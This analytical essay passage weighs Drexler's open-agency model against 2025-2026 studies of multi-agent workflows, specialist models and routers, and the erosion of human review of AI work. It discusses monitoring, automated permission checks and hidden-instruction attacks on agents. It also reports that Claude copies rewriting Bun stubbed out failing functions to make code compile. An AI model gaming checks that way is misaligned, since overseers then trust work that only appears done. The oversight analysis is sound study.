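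*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) compares running a workflow with separate copies of one model in different roles, such as solver and reviewer, to running the same workflow with a single copy that plays every role in turn within one conversation. With GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks and two kinds of workflow, the scores differed by two points or less in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the remaining comparison, the single copy scored 68.4 and the separate copies 72.1.

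The single conversation was often cheaper because a model can store its processing of earlier text instead of rereading it. On the same set of questions, the estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. Xu and colleagues calculated the savings assuming ideal storage and didn't measure actual charges.

They present this as a case for using one agent, but it is also good news for Drexler, because separate copies did about as well as one continuous conversation. Keeping the roles apart, as he wants for safety, made these systems more expensive but only slightly less accurate.

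Dividing the work can lower performance in proof-writing. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write computer programs together with mathematical proofs that the programs were correct, and software checked the proofs. In one design, a single agent wrote an attempt, read the error messages and tried again. In the other, the system split the proof into parts and gave them to separate agents, which could request a change to the program if their part could not be proved. With Claude 4.5 Opus, the single-agent design solved 74.1% of the tasks and the divided design solved 66.7%. The single-agent design also solved more tasks with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but with Gemini 3 Pro it solved 55.6%, compared with 57.7% for the divided design.

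The divided system could take up to 1,024 turns per problem and the sequential one 512, so a lack of turns doesn't explain the losses. In return, people could follow the divided system's progress part by part. An open agency might reasonably accept a score seven points lower for that legibility on some jobs, but on others the lower score would be a serious handicap.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies to see how a single agent performs under a fairer comparison. Researchers often compare a group of agents with one answer from one model. A stronger baseline takes several independent answers from the same model and uses the majority answer. In one of the nine studies, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time on average, more often than a single answer (67.0%) but less often than a majority vote among five answers (74.7%).

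In the audit, groups of agents scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. Of 123 comparisons in which the group had beaten a single answer, 53 showed no advantage over repeated sampling. The nine audited studies overlap with the others described here, including Tran and Kiela's, so the audit is mostly a more careful reading of the same evidence.

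Majority voting is easy when every answer is a number or a letter, but impossible when the answers are four different plans for a factory, each with its own site and suppliers. The audit's results are encouraging for having several models propose plans independently, but they can't show how well critics and people would compare those plans.

### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

The effect of dividing the work on performance varies very widely around the average. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget for each. The six benchmarks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and terminal commands.

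Several agents improved most over a single agent on financial analysis, where a coordinator could hand out separate parts of the task and check the results. The best result there was a relative improvement of 80.8%, which would raise a score of 30 to about 54. The largest decline was on game planning, where each move depends on the ones before. Every arrangement of several agents did worse than a single agent on that benchmark, by 39% to 70%.

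When agents worked independently and nobody checked their output before the system combined it, errors multiplied 17.2-fold by Kim and colleagues' measure. With a central coordinator, they multiplied 4.4-fold. That is still high, but the difference supports Drexler's view that work should pass through a critic before anything depends on it.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already do more than 45% of a task. This could become a problem for open agencies as models improve, since more tasks will pass that threshold. But people will also attempt harder tasks, and the threshold comes from a statistical model that explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. The statistical model is better at choosing between designs, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out configurations.

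When planning a battery factory, separate teams can check suppliers, simulate fires and read the building code at the same time. The construction schedule is harder to divide, because moving one machine changes the floor, the wiring and the order of deliveries. A sensible open agency would give the whole schedule to one component and divide the remaining work among others.

Who designs the division of work also matters. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six frameworks that automatically design teams of agents against a majority vote among five answers from one model. Across tests of mathematics, science questions, software repair and web research, the vote usually did better, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the teams helped. Jwalapuram and colleagues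 also found that many roles in the automatic designs duplicated one another, and that many teams did little more than sample answers repeatedly.

Anchan and Sen then built a task that should suit a team of agents. Each problem contains tables of share prices and a set of trades by several investors, and the task is to identify which investor reached a certain profit first or last. The automatic teams still gained little, but a team designed by people raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. One agent parsed the question. Then, for each investor, one agent found the relevant prices and another calculated the profits. Python code coordinated the agents and chose the final answer. They report that the whole run cost about $555, compared with $478 for the vote.

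This is the strongest result for divided work in any of the experiments, and it comes from a design with bounded tasks and explicit handoffs. The conditions were also favourable, because the designers knew the form of every question in advance and replaced part of the model's job with code that doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. Some of the 39.5 points must come from these advantages. The same design raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, so dividing the work can't make up for a model's failure at the individual steps.

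*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes an extreme case of dividing work among agents. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent received only the strategy and the current position of the disks, and chose one move. Several agents voted on each move until one option was far enough ahead. The system finished without a mistake.

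The ledger model shows why this worked. With a handoff cost of 0.02, the chance of success after a million handoffs would be at most e^−20,000, which is effectively zero. Even a cost of one in a million would cap the chance at about 37%. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this cost by handing over the complete position of the disks instead of a summary, so no information was lost. Voting among short, simple answers then dealt with errors in individual moves.

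Few real projects have a state that can be described in a paragraph. The state of a half-built factory project includes what the contractor promised on the phone and why the managers turned down the other site. The agents in the puzzle were also given the strategy, so the experiment shows that divided systems can carry out a known plan very reliably, but it doesn't test whether they can produce one.

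### Two results at the frontier

Most of these experiments use models well behind the best ones of late 2026. Scores for newer systems come from tests that weren't designed to show whether dividing the work lowers performance.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The AI co-mathematician, a multi-agent system, scored 48% on Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6%, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026. These scores don't show whether a strong model makes a team of agents unnecessary, because Astra is a different, newer model and the set of problems had changed. In June 2026 Epoch had published a corrected version of FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all levels. Measuring the effect of dividing the work would require running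 Astra alone and in a team, on the same problems and with the same budget.

The other case does hold the model fixed. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects the model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like comparison with other models.

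A gap of 37 points with no change of model shows that the system around a model can matter enormously. It also fits the idea that handling a long context well helps a great deal. But the comparison wasn't between one agent and several, and neither score involved people choosing among plans. If anything, better context management weakens the performance case for dividing work, since a single agent that loses less over a long task gains less from handing over to a fresh one. An open agency could use the same context-management features inside each component, so they don't settle which design would perform better.

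### Work without an answer key

All of these tests have checkable answers, such as a ledger's balance, a proof's validity, or the final position of the disks in a puzzle. The experimenters can therefore measure within minutes how much a handoff hurts performance. In a three-year project, the harm might surface in the second year, when a contractor finds that the people who ordered the steel were never told about an assumption in the original survey. It might also never surface, because there is no second project without the handoff to compare with.

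The tests also fix the goal at the start. Managers of real projects change their minds, sometimes because they see a plan and realize they wanted something else. When one component writes a summary for the next, some information may be lost, but people can read and correct the summary before the next stage begins. In the ledger model, the summary counts only as a loss because no person is there to use it.

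Human choices could improve or worsen the result. They take time and can be poor, but people may also have information that no model in the system has, such as which supplier let the company down last time. The data processing inequality doesn't apply to information from outside the system. None of these experiments compares the same model on the same long project with and without people making choices between stages.

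## One general model or many specialised ones

Most experiments on divided work give every role to copies of one general model. In a 2019 report, Drexler instead expected broad capability to come mainly from combining components that each do one kind of work well, much as a company combines chemists, accountants and engineers. The choice affects safety as well as cost, because a component that has never learned chemistry can't misuse it.

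### Why Drexler expected specialists

Drexler argued that no single service needs every skill and that many bodies of knowledge have little to do with one another. People learn organic chemistry and financial management separately and lose almost nothing by it, and he expected machine learning to follow the same pattern. He asked what data and scoring rule could train one undifferentiated system both to drive well and to make witty conversation. Given the range of human knowledge, he found it "difficult to imagine" what generalisation by a single system could mean.

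He also thought developers would want to reuse parts they had already tested. Driving data rarely shows children chasing balls into the road, but children chase balls all the time in playgrounds. A separate component trained to predict human behaviour in both settings could therefore make a car safer than one trained only on roads. Developers could also reuse it in other products.

His third reason was the argument from optimisation, in which counting computing costs against a system strips out skills that its task doesn't need.

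To combine the specialists, he imagined a map on which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers an area. The system would send each request to the nearest service. If no service covered the request, a slower one would build a new service for it. Online shops already used the same mathematics to match customers with products.

### The case for general training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubted that tasks would divide so neatly. His example in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) was the essay itself. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

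Ngo accepted that a general AI might have modules, but he objected to requiring that people specify them, or at least understand what each one does and how they connect. Systems that learned their own internal structure were already beating systems with hand-designed parts, because people don't know what the best structures look like. He also pointed out that humans use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once, in a single system that can also learn new tasks quickly, and that system would look much more like an AGI than a service.

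He objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, was more sympathetic. He thought Drexler's scenario was more likely than any single alternative, since it mostly extended existing trends, but not more likely than all the alternatives combined. But he predicted that if researchers found one general learning algorithm that worked for everything, someone would build an AGI agent with it, because the agent could bring large economic benefits that services hadn't already provided.

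Another participant in that discussion replied that a general algorithm need not be an agent, because developers could put the same algorithm inside every service and each service would still do only its own job. Shah mostly agreed but did not change his prediction about what people would build.

### How the forecast turned out

General language models became the base for most uses of AI. Companies now take one model and adapt it, through prompts and further training, to translate, write code or answer medical questions. Ngo forecast this better than Drexler did. No service needs every skill, but this mattered less than Drexler thought, because keeping unused skills in a shared model is often cheaper than building a separate system for each job. Developers do reuse a well-tested part, as he predicted, but that part is usually the general model.

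Ngo's forecast had a weakness too. He gave weight to the idea that general intelligence would come from training agents in simulated worlds, but language models gained most of their breadth from predicting text. This is consistent with Drexler's claim that broad ability can arise without a goal-seeking agent. Shah's condition has been roughly half met. One family of methods now covers a very wide range of tasks, but developers first sold it as chatbots and other services and later turned to long-running agents.

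Specialisation can also arise inside a single system, where it doesn't help people steer. Drexler cited a 2017 translation system in which a managing component passed each piece of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, called experts. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of the text during training, without anyone assigning them roles. Developers have since used this design, called mixture of experts, inside large language models. It supports Drexler's view that dividing labour is efficient, but it supports Ngo's view at least as much, because the division emerged from training and people can't readily inspect or interrupt the exchanges between experts.

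### Where small models match large ones

Small models can still beat the largest ones on a narrow task if developers train them for it. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested models on relation extraction, which means identifying how two things in a passage are related, such as a person working for a company. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

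| Model | Trained for this task? | Worked examples in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Yes | 2 | 0.844 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Yes | 2 | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Yes | None | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | None | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | None | 0.662 |

The third row shows that the small model's advantage comes mostly from training, not from the examples in its prompt. It probably learned some of each benchmark's labelling conventions, which GPT-5.4 had to infer from a list of labels. The large models might catch up if they were trained too, but they would cost a company much more to run.

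Medical coding shows a similar pattern. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) tested models on matching patients' notes to disease categories from the World Health Organization's classification. Several medical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat the best general model on every measure, and gained most on one that gives rare diseases the same weight as common ones. One run of GPT-5 over 1,514 notes cost more than $40, or nearly 3 cents a note.

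*Exstill* (2026), a chip developer's report, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They also estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three agent frameworks made to large models, leaving the rest for a large model.

The savings in a finished product can be much smaller. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a diagnosis system built on a small medical model and calculates that it costs $72 for 10,000 cases, against $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year would save between $38 and $56, which might pay for an hour of an engineer's time. At that volume, a better reason to choose the small model is that the hospital can run it on its own machines.

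Specialising doesn't always improve accuracy either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared versions of a model that researchers had trained further to reason in Greek. The versions' scores differed by 5.8 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the subject. But rerunning the same training with a different random starting point could shift a score by 7.7 points, so no version was clearly the best in any subject. Some of the specialised versions used 268 to 294 words per correct answer, compared with 1,352 for the original model. When the researchers counted tokens, the unit companies usually charge by, the difference shrank and for some models reversed.

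These results favour specialised models when the task stays the same, somebody has collected good examples of it, and the volume is high enough to justify the work. Reading invoices for the battery factory would meet these conditions, but working out what to do about wet ground in the eighth month wouldn't, because the company may face that problem only once.

### Choosing a model for each request

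A company that keeps several models needs a router, a program that decides which model receives each request. The router does the job of Drexler's map. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculated that a perfect router, which always picks the best model for a request, would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model, or could instead match that model's quality at 85% lower cost.

The possible gain is even larger if the choice is made after the models have answered. A free judge that always recognised the best answer would cut errors by 66% with one attempt and by 82% with ten. This is encouraging for Drexler because an open agency also chooses among finished proposals, but managers who review factory plans cost money and can make mistakes.

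Real routers fall well short of these limits, mainly because they often fail to pick an available model that could have answered correctly. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on more than 400,000 test items with 33 models. The models had complementary strengths, but most routing methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

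Savings depend heavily on the requests and on the models in the pool. *LLMRank* (2025) reported a router whose quality was only 1.8% below that of the 2023 model GPT-4-1106, at nearly a twelfth of the cost. The cheapest model in its pool, Mistral-7B, cost about 24 times less than GPT-4-1106, so each easy request it could handle saved a lot of money. RouteLLM, a 2024 router, was claimed to cut costs by more than half. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that it did so only on a test of conversation, where costs fell by a factor of 3.66. Costs fell by factors of 1.49 on school mathematics and 1.41 on general-knowledge questions.

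With the strong models of 2026, the savings can nearly disappear. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that no single model led on every kind of task. On its tests, choosing perfectly between two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, gave the full benefit of choosing among all of them. Picking the cheapest model within one point of the best saved only about 5%, because when Sol won, it usually won by a wide margin. Sol and Fable are both general models, so these results support keeping two generalists with different strengths, but offer little support for a large collection of narrow systems.

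### A theoretical argument for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that general models will fall behind as the range of tasks grows, and that systems of specialised agents are a better route to AGI. They call the problem the "Average Trap". Training one model on K tasks means finding one set of parameters, θ, that gives the lowest average loss. Each task k would do best with its own setting, θₖ*. The shared setting is a compromise, and it adds a loss of roughly

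Σ (αₖ/2) (θ − θₖ*)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ*),

where αₖ is how common the task is and Hₖ measures how quickly its loss rises away from its best setting.

A model with a single parameter θ might have two equally common tasks, with losses of θ² and (θ − 2)². The first loss is lowest at θ = 0 and the second at θ = 2. The best shared value is 1, which gives each task a loss of 1, while two specialised models would have no loss. If the second task's loss were tripled, the best shared value would move to 1.5 and the first task's loss would rise to 2.25.

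A real network has billions of parameters and can usually identify the task from the prompt. Training may therefore find parameter values that suit both tasks, which would eliminate the penalty. Liao and colleagues accept that the penalty is mild for closely related tasks, but they expect it to become serious for a system as broad as AGI.

Another argument for specialised models is that they need far less data. If a learner's inputs vary in D independent ways, and it has no prior information about their structure, its error falls in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of examples. Halving the error then takes 2^D times as much data, or about a million times as much when D is 20. A specialist whose part of the problem varies in only 5 ways needs 32 times as much.

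This comparison strongly favours the specialists. It assumes that somebody has already divided the tasks correctly and that the router almost never makes mistakes, while the single model receives no information about any structure in its data. Ngo's objection was that people don't know how to make that division. The basic calculation also assumes that the tasks have almost nothing in common, but translating a contract and summarising it both require understanding the contract.

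Liao and colleagues consider routing mistakes separately. Adding specialists creates more chances to pick the wrong one, and a narrower specialist does worse on a request meant for another. They conclude that there is a best number of specialists. Their conclusion is plausible, but in their formula the term for the benefit of specialising also gets worse as the number of specialists rises. The best number can therefore be above one only if finer division makes each task simpler, an effect the formula leaves out.

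### General models in separate roles

Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He argued that language models still fit his account, since one general model can provide many distinct services, and its breadth makes it easier to adapt to each. He conceded that these models considerably weaken his argument that a unitary agent would be too complex to build, though he didn't think they defeat it. He wrote that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought.

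The reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast much easier to satisfy. In 2019, he expected separate components to supply skills such as translating, programming and discussing medicine, so a single network that could do all three would have counted against the forecast. After the revision, almost any bounded use of such a network counts as support for the forecast.

The revision does keep roles separate, because a company can limit what each copy of a general model can access and do as easily as it could with a specialised one.

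But the revision gives up most of the safety that would have come from narrow competence. In 2019 Drexler suggested that people could supervise an opaque system by watching which services it calls. If a system that organises food production called a service for making nerve poisons, for example, a monitor could raise an alarm. This works only while the dangerous knowledge sits in a separate component. A general model may already contain the chemistry, so a monitor would have no call to detect. The company would have to rely more on training the model to refuse and on checking its output, and both are harder to trust when the model is very capable.

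A company can recover some of this protection by using small models where the job allows. A half-billion-parameter model that copies suppliers' names and amounts from invoices probably has too little knowledge to plan a fraud. A planning model is much harder to specialise, because a task such as choosing a factory site requires some knowledge of law, chemistry, finance and local politics. The company will want its most capable general model for planning, which shapes everything the other components do.

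## What human steering costs and whether competition removes it

In an open agency, the work may have to wait while people read plans and choose among them. A rival that lets its system act without asking anyone saves that time. If the saving is large enough, competition could remove people from the process even if everybody agrees that their involvement makes it safer.

### Why tools might become agents

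Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that an AI system that acts saves people more time than one that only advises, and that it also learns and reasons better.

An AI system that acts without human steering saves time by directly providing the result people want. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and might prefer not to drive at all. A trader can't act on even excellent advice fast enough if the price will last only a few microseconds. Gwern adds that the better a system gets, the more a company gains by removing the person who checks it. The company may even accept a somewhat worse system if it is faster or cheaper.

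A less obvious advantage is that a program can learn from fewer tests when it chooses them itself. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a battery cell starts to fail, to within about a tenth of a degree. Testing temperatures at random would take roughly a thousand tests. A program that chooses each temperature can start at 50, see which half of the range contains the answer, and keep halving, which takes about ten tests.

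Gwern collects many cases of this kind from machine learning. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It reached a superhuman level only after it began playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the human games didn't contain.

Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, which makes it a tool, so the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool. The proof is right about capability if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, but it doesn't show that the agent would hold back whenever its owners wanted it to.

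If people approve only the final actions, they give up much of the time saved but keep most of the better learning.

| What the system chooses for itself | Example | Does approval of final actions prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of its input to study, and for how long | Spending more computation on the hard part of a problem | No |
| Which examples to learn from | Asking for labels on the pictures that would teach it most | No |
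| The design of the next model | An automatic search over network designs | No, though people can test the new model before using it |
| Which experiments to run | AlphaGo's games against itself | Not in a simulation, but in a real laboratory each experiment is an action |

Requiring a person to approve every real experiment slows the learning. The laboratory can reduce this delay by approving tests in batches, for example up to 500 tests on cells in one room. Gwern's essay is therefore a strong argument against an AI that may only answer questions, but a weaker one against an open agency, whose components can search, simulate and experiment within a budget.

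### The arithmetic of delay

Gwern measures the cost in time with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose people still do a share *h* of the original work, at their original speed, and AI does the rest *s* times faster. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

However large *s* becomes, this can't exceed 1/h.

| Share of the work left to people | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | If 100 times faster | Limit |
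|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The middle row shows why the pressure grows as AI improves. If AI is 10 times faster than people, a company that leaves them a tenth of the work loses about half of the possible speed-up. If AI is 100 times faster, the company loses more than nine tenths. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm could never more than double its speed if a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, a limit no such firm could accept.

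Most projects have other slow steps, though, so people cause a smaller share of the delay. Suppose that pouring concrete and installing machines take up 40% of the battery factory's three years, whoever is in charge, and that human decisions take up 10%. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the factory would take 18 months. Handing the human decisions to AI as well would cut that to a little over 14 months. A software company has no construction to wait for, so human review takes up a larger share of its remaining time.

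The formula also assumes that other work stops while people do their share. If both can happen at the same time, people need not delay anything.

### Guidance from outside the loop

Chapter 24 of the 2019 report builds on this possibility in the case of AI research, where AI systems help develop better AI systems and the pressure for speed may be strongest. Drexler separates three roles for people. They *participate* when they carry out a research step, which may delay the next one. They *guide* the research when they set objectives and assess results. They *monitor* it when they watch where information and resources go, so they can intervene if something looks dangerous. Only participation has to happen inside the research loop, so a laboratory could automate every step and still keep people as guides and monitors.

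Drexler relies on the idea that basic research need not affect the outside world directly, since a new training method does nothing until someone uses it to build an application. He leaves applications out of the chapter and expects many of them to need extensive human involvement. His idea about basic research has become less convincing. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that laboratories use their newest models internally before release, and that recent serious incidents involved models the public couldn't use.

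Monitoring also gets harder as the loop speeds up. If a monitor takes one day to notice a problem, a loop running 100 times faster than human researchers will by then have done 100 days of their work. People can stay outside the loop without slowing it, but they need automatic limits that act faster than people can.

In Chapter 27, Drexler accepts that competition between companies or armies will push them to hand over fast, tactical decisions to AI, such as guiding a missile or placing a trade. He thinks strategic decisions are different because quality matters more than speed. For example, American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, although it allows for a counterstrike within minutes. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them. In an emergency, a leader could glance at a menu of good options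 and make "a quick, gut choice". Drexler therefore expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

He is probably right that leaders will want to keep the authority, but they could keep it formally and still lose most of their control. A leader who chooses by gut from a list of options has little control if an AI system wrote all of them. Gwern describes how this can happen to the people below the leaders. The US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that the workload was slowly leading the pilots it had to approve decisions without scrutiny.

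### When code outpaces its reviewers

Software companies offer the best recent evidence, because they record who wrote each change to the code and who checked it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged changes (proposed changes that became part of the company's code).

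The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. He et al. estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracting the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with use. Their cautious estimate is a 1.46-fold gain by April 2026. The raw number of changes per active developer had more than doubled by then, but other things had changed at the company too. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

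By then AI had written about 90% of the changes. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
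| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Nearly all the human review that was lost had included comments. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. The company had kept up by having work bypass its reviewers, much as one would expect from Gwern's argument.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring about automated review, but these measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found, or code that nobody will understand in two years. The target also rewarded merged changes but not careful review, so other companies could get a different result by setting a different target.

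Where people still reviewed changes, AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. In contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from the five agents it examined merged faster on average than people's did, although changes from four of the five drew more comments. The faster merging may be partly because people give some agents easier jobs.

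Adding an AI reviewer doesn't reliably clear the queue either. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), bot-written changes that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed were 21.5% less likely to be merged at any given moment than those it hadn't.

Evidence from one company can't establish an industry trend, but Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects. The projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line.

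### One engineer and a million lines

A much faster project shows what supervision can mean when nobody could read all the code. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had copies of Claude translate Bun, a widely used program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the work took 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he is an interested party.

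At its peak, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added just over a million lines. Even reading one line a second without sleeping, Sumner could not have read them all in 11 days.

He supervised the process instead. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, had it write up the results as a guide, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. About 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the new code without the writer's reasoning and were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

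Sumner read samples of the output and changed the instructions when he saw a recurring problem. Early on, several copies ran commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, so he had Claude forbid those commands. Later, when the copies were trying to get the code to compile, some replaced the failing functions with empty placeholders, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to make them reject such workarounds. Before merging, he checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies and compared a good deal of the old and new code himself. He also made sure that Bun's tests, which include over a million separate checks, were actually running, and all of them passed.

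This is close to what Drexler describes, because separate components proposed and criticised, and one person guided and monitored without approving each step. Sumner also divides the decisions as chapter 27 does. He names two big questions, whether to rewrite everything at once and how to keep the program the same, and writes that "everything else is tactics".

The conditions were unusually good, though. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the tests worked in either language. Even so, 19 known faults got through, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the version developers use for testing worked, but Rust left a necessary step out of the version users receive. A person comparing the two programs could easily have missed it too. A battery factory has no old version to compare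 with and no set of a million checks to run, so its managers would have to judge much more for themselves.

### Approving actions one at a time

Many coding agents ask permission before each action, which is the most direct form of human control, but people don't seem to use it very carefully. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But a person who has clicked "yes" fifty times is unlikely to read the next request closely.

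Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. Resilient Cyber reports from it that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki adds that the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from participating to monitoring, which fits Drexler's argument as long as they keep monitoring.

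Anthropic has since made an automated check the default in Claude Code (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, in which case the agent looks for another route. Anthropic reports that in its own testing the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on several of its plans. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that the check would still have failed to stop the action in 11% of cases. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

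These results raise the possibility that people add nothing to a decision, or make it worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and people won games by choosing well among them, which is the role Drexler gives people. From about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by the opposing human, some as trivial as a misclick. People now help mostly by preparing opening moves.

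Experiments outside chess support the same conclusion. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when the person was the stronger of the two and hurt when the AI was. The experiments used older systems, but stronger AI should make the second case more common.

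Chess has one fixed goal, but managers choosing a factory site must also decide which goals matter most. Even if an AI system could predict the effects of each site better than they can, they would still have to choose between lower costs and a cleaner river. Human approval is most valuable for choices like this and when people know facts the system lacks, and least valuable for routine actions such as repeated requests to edit files.

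People may also become worse at judging work as they delegate more of it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at finding errors, and were not significantly more efficient on average.

### What the laboratories are building

The leading AI companies are automating their own research as well as their customers' work. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own measurements, it had already reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the intern and still set the company's research priorities.

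Anthropic's measure of the share of its research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues quote the definition of leading as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects and approves. This is nominally compatible with an open agency, but they point out that a person can fill that role without understanding the work.

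Some employees at AI companies say their understanding is already slipping. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I don't understand why". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a future stage in which Claude starts most of the agents itself and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". This is close to the guidance and monitoring Drexler describes, except that an AI system would decide which jobs to start.

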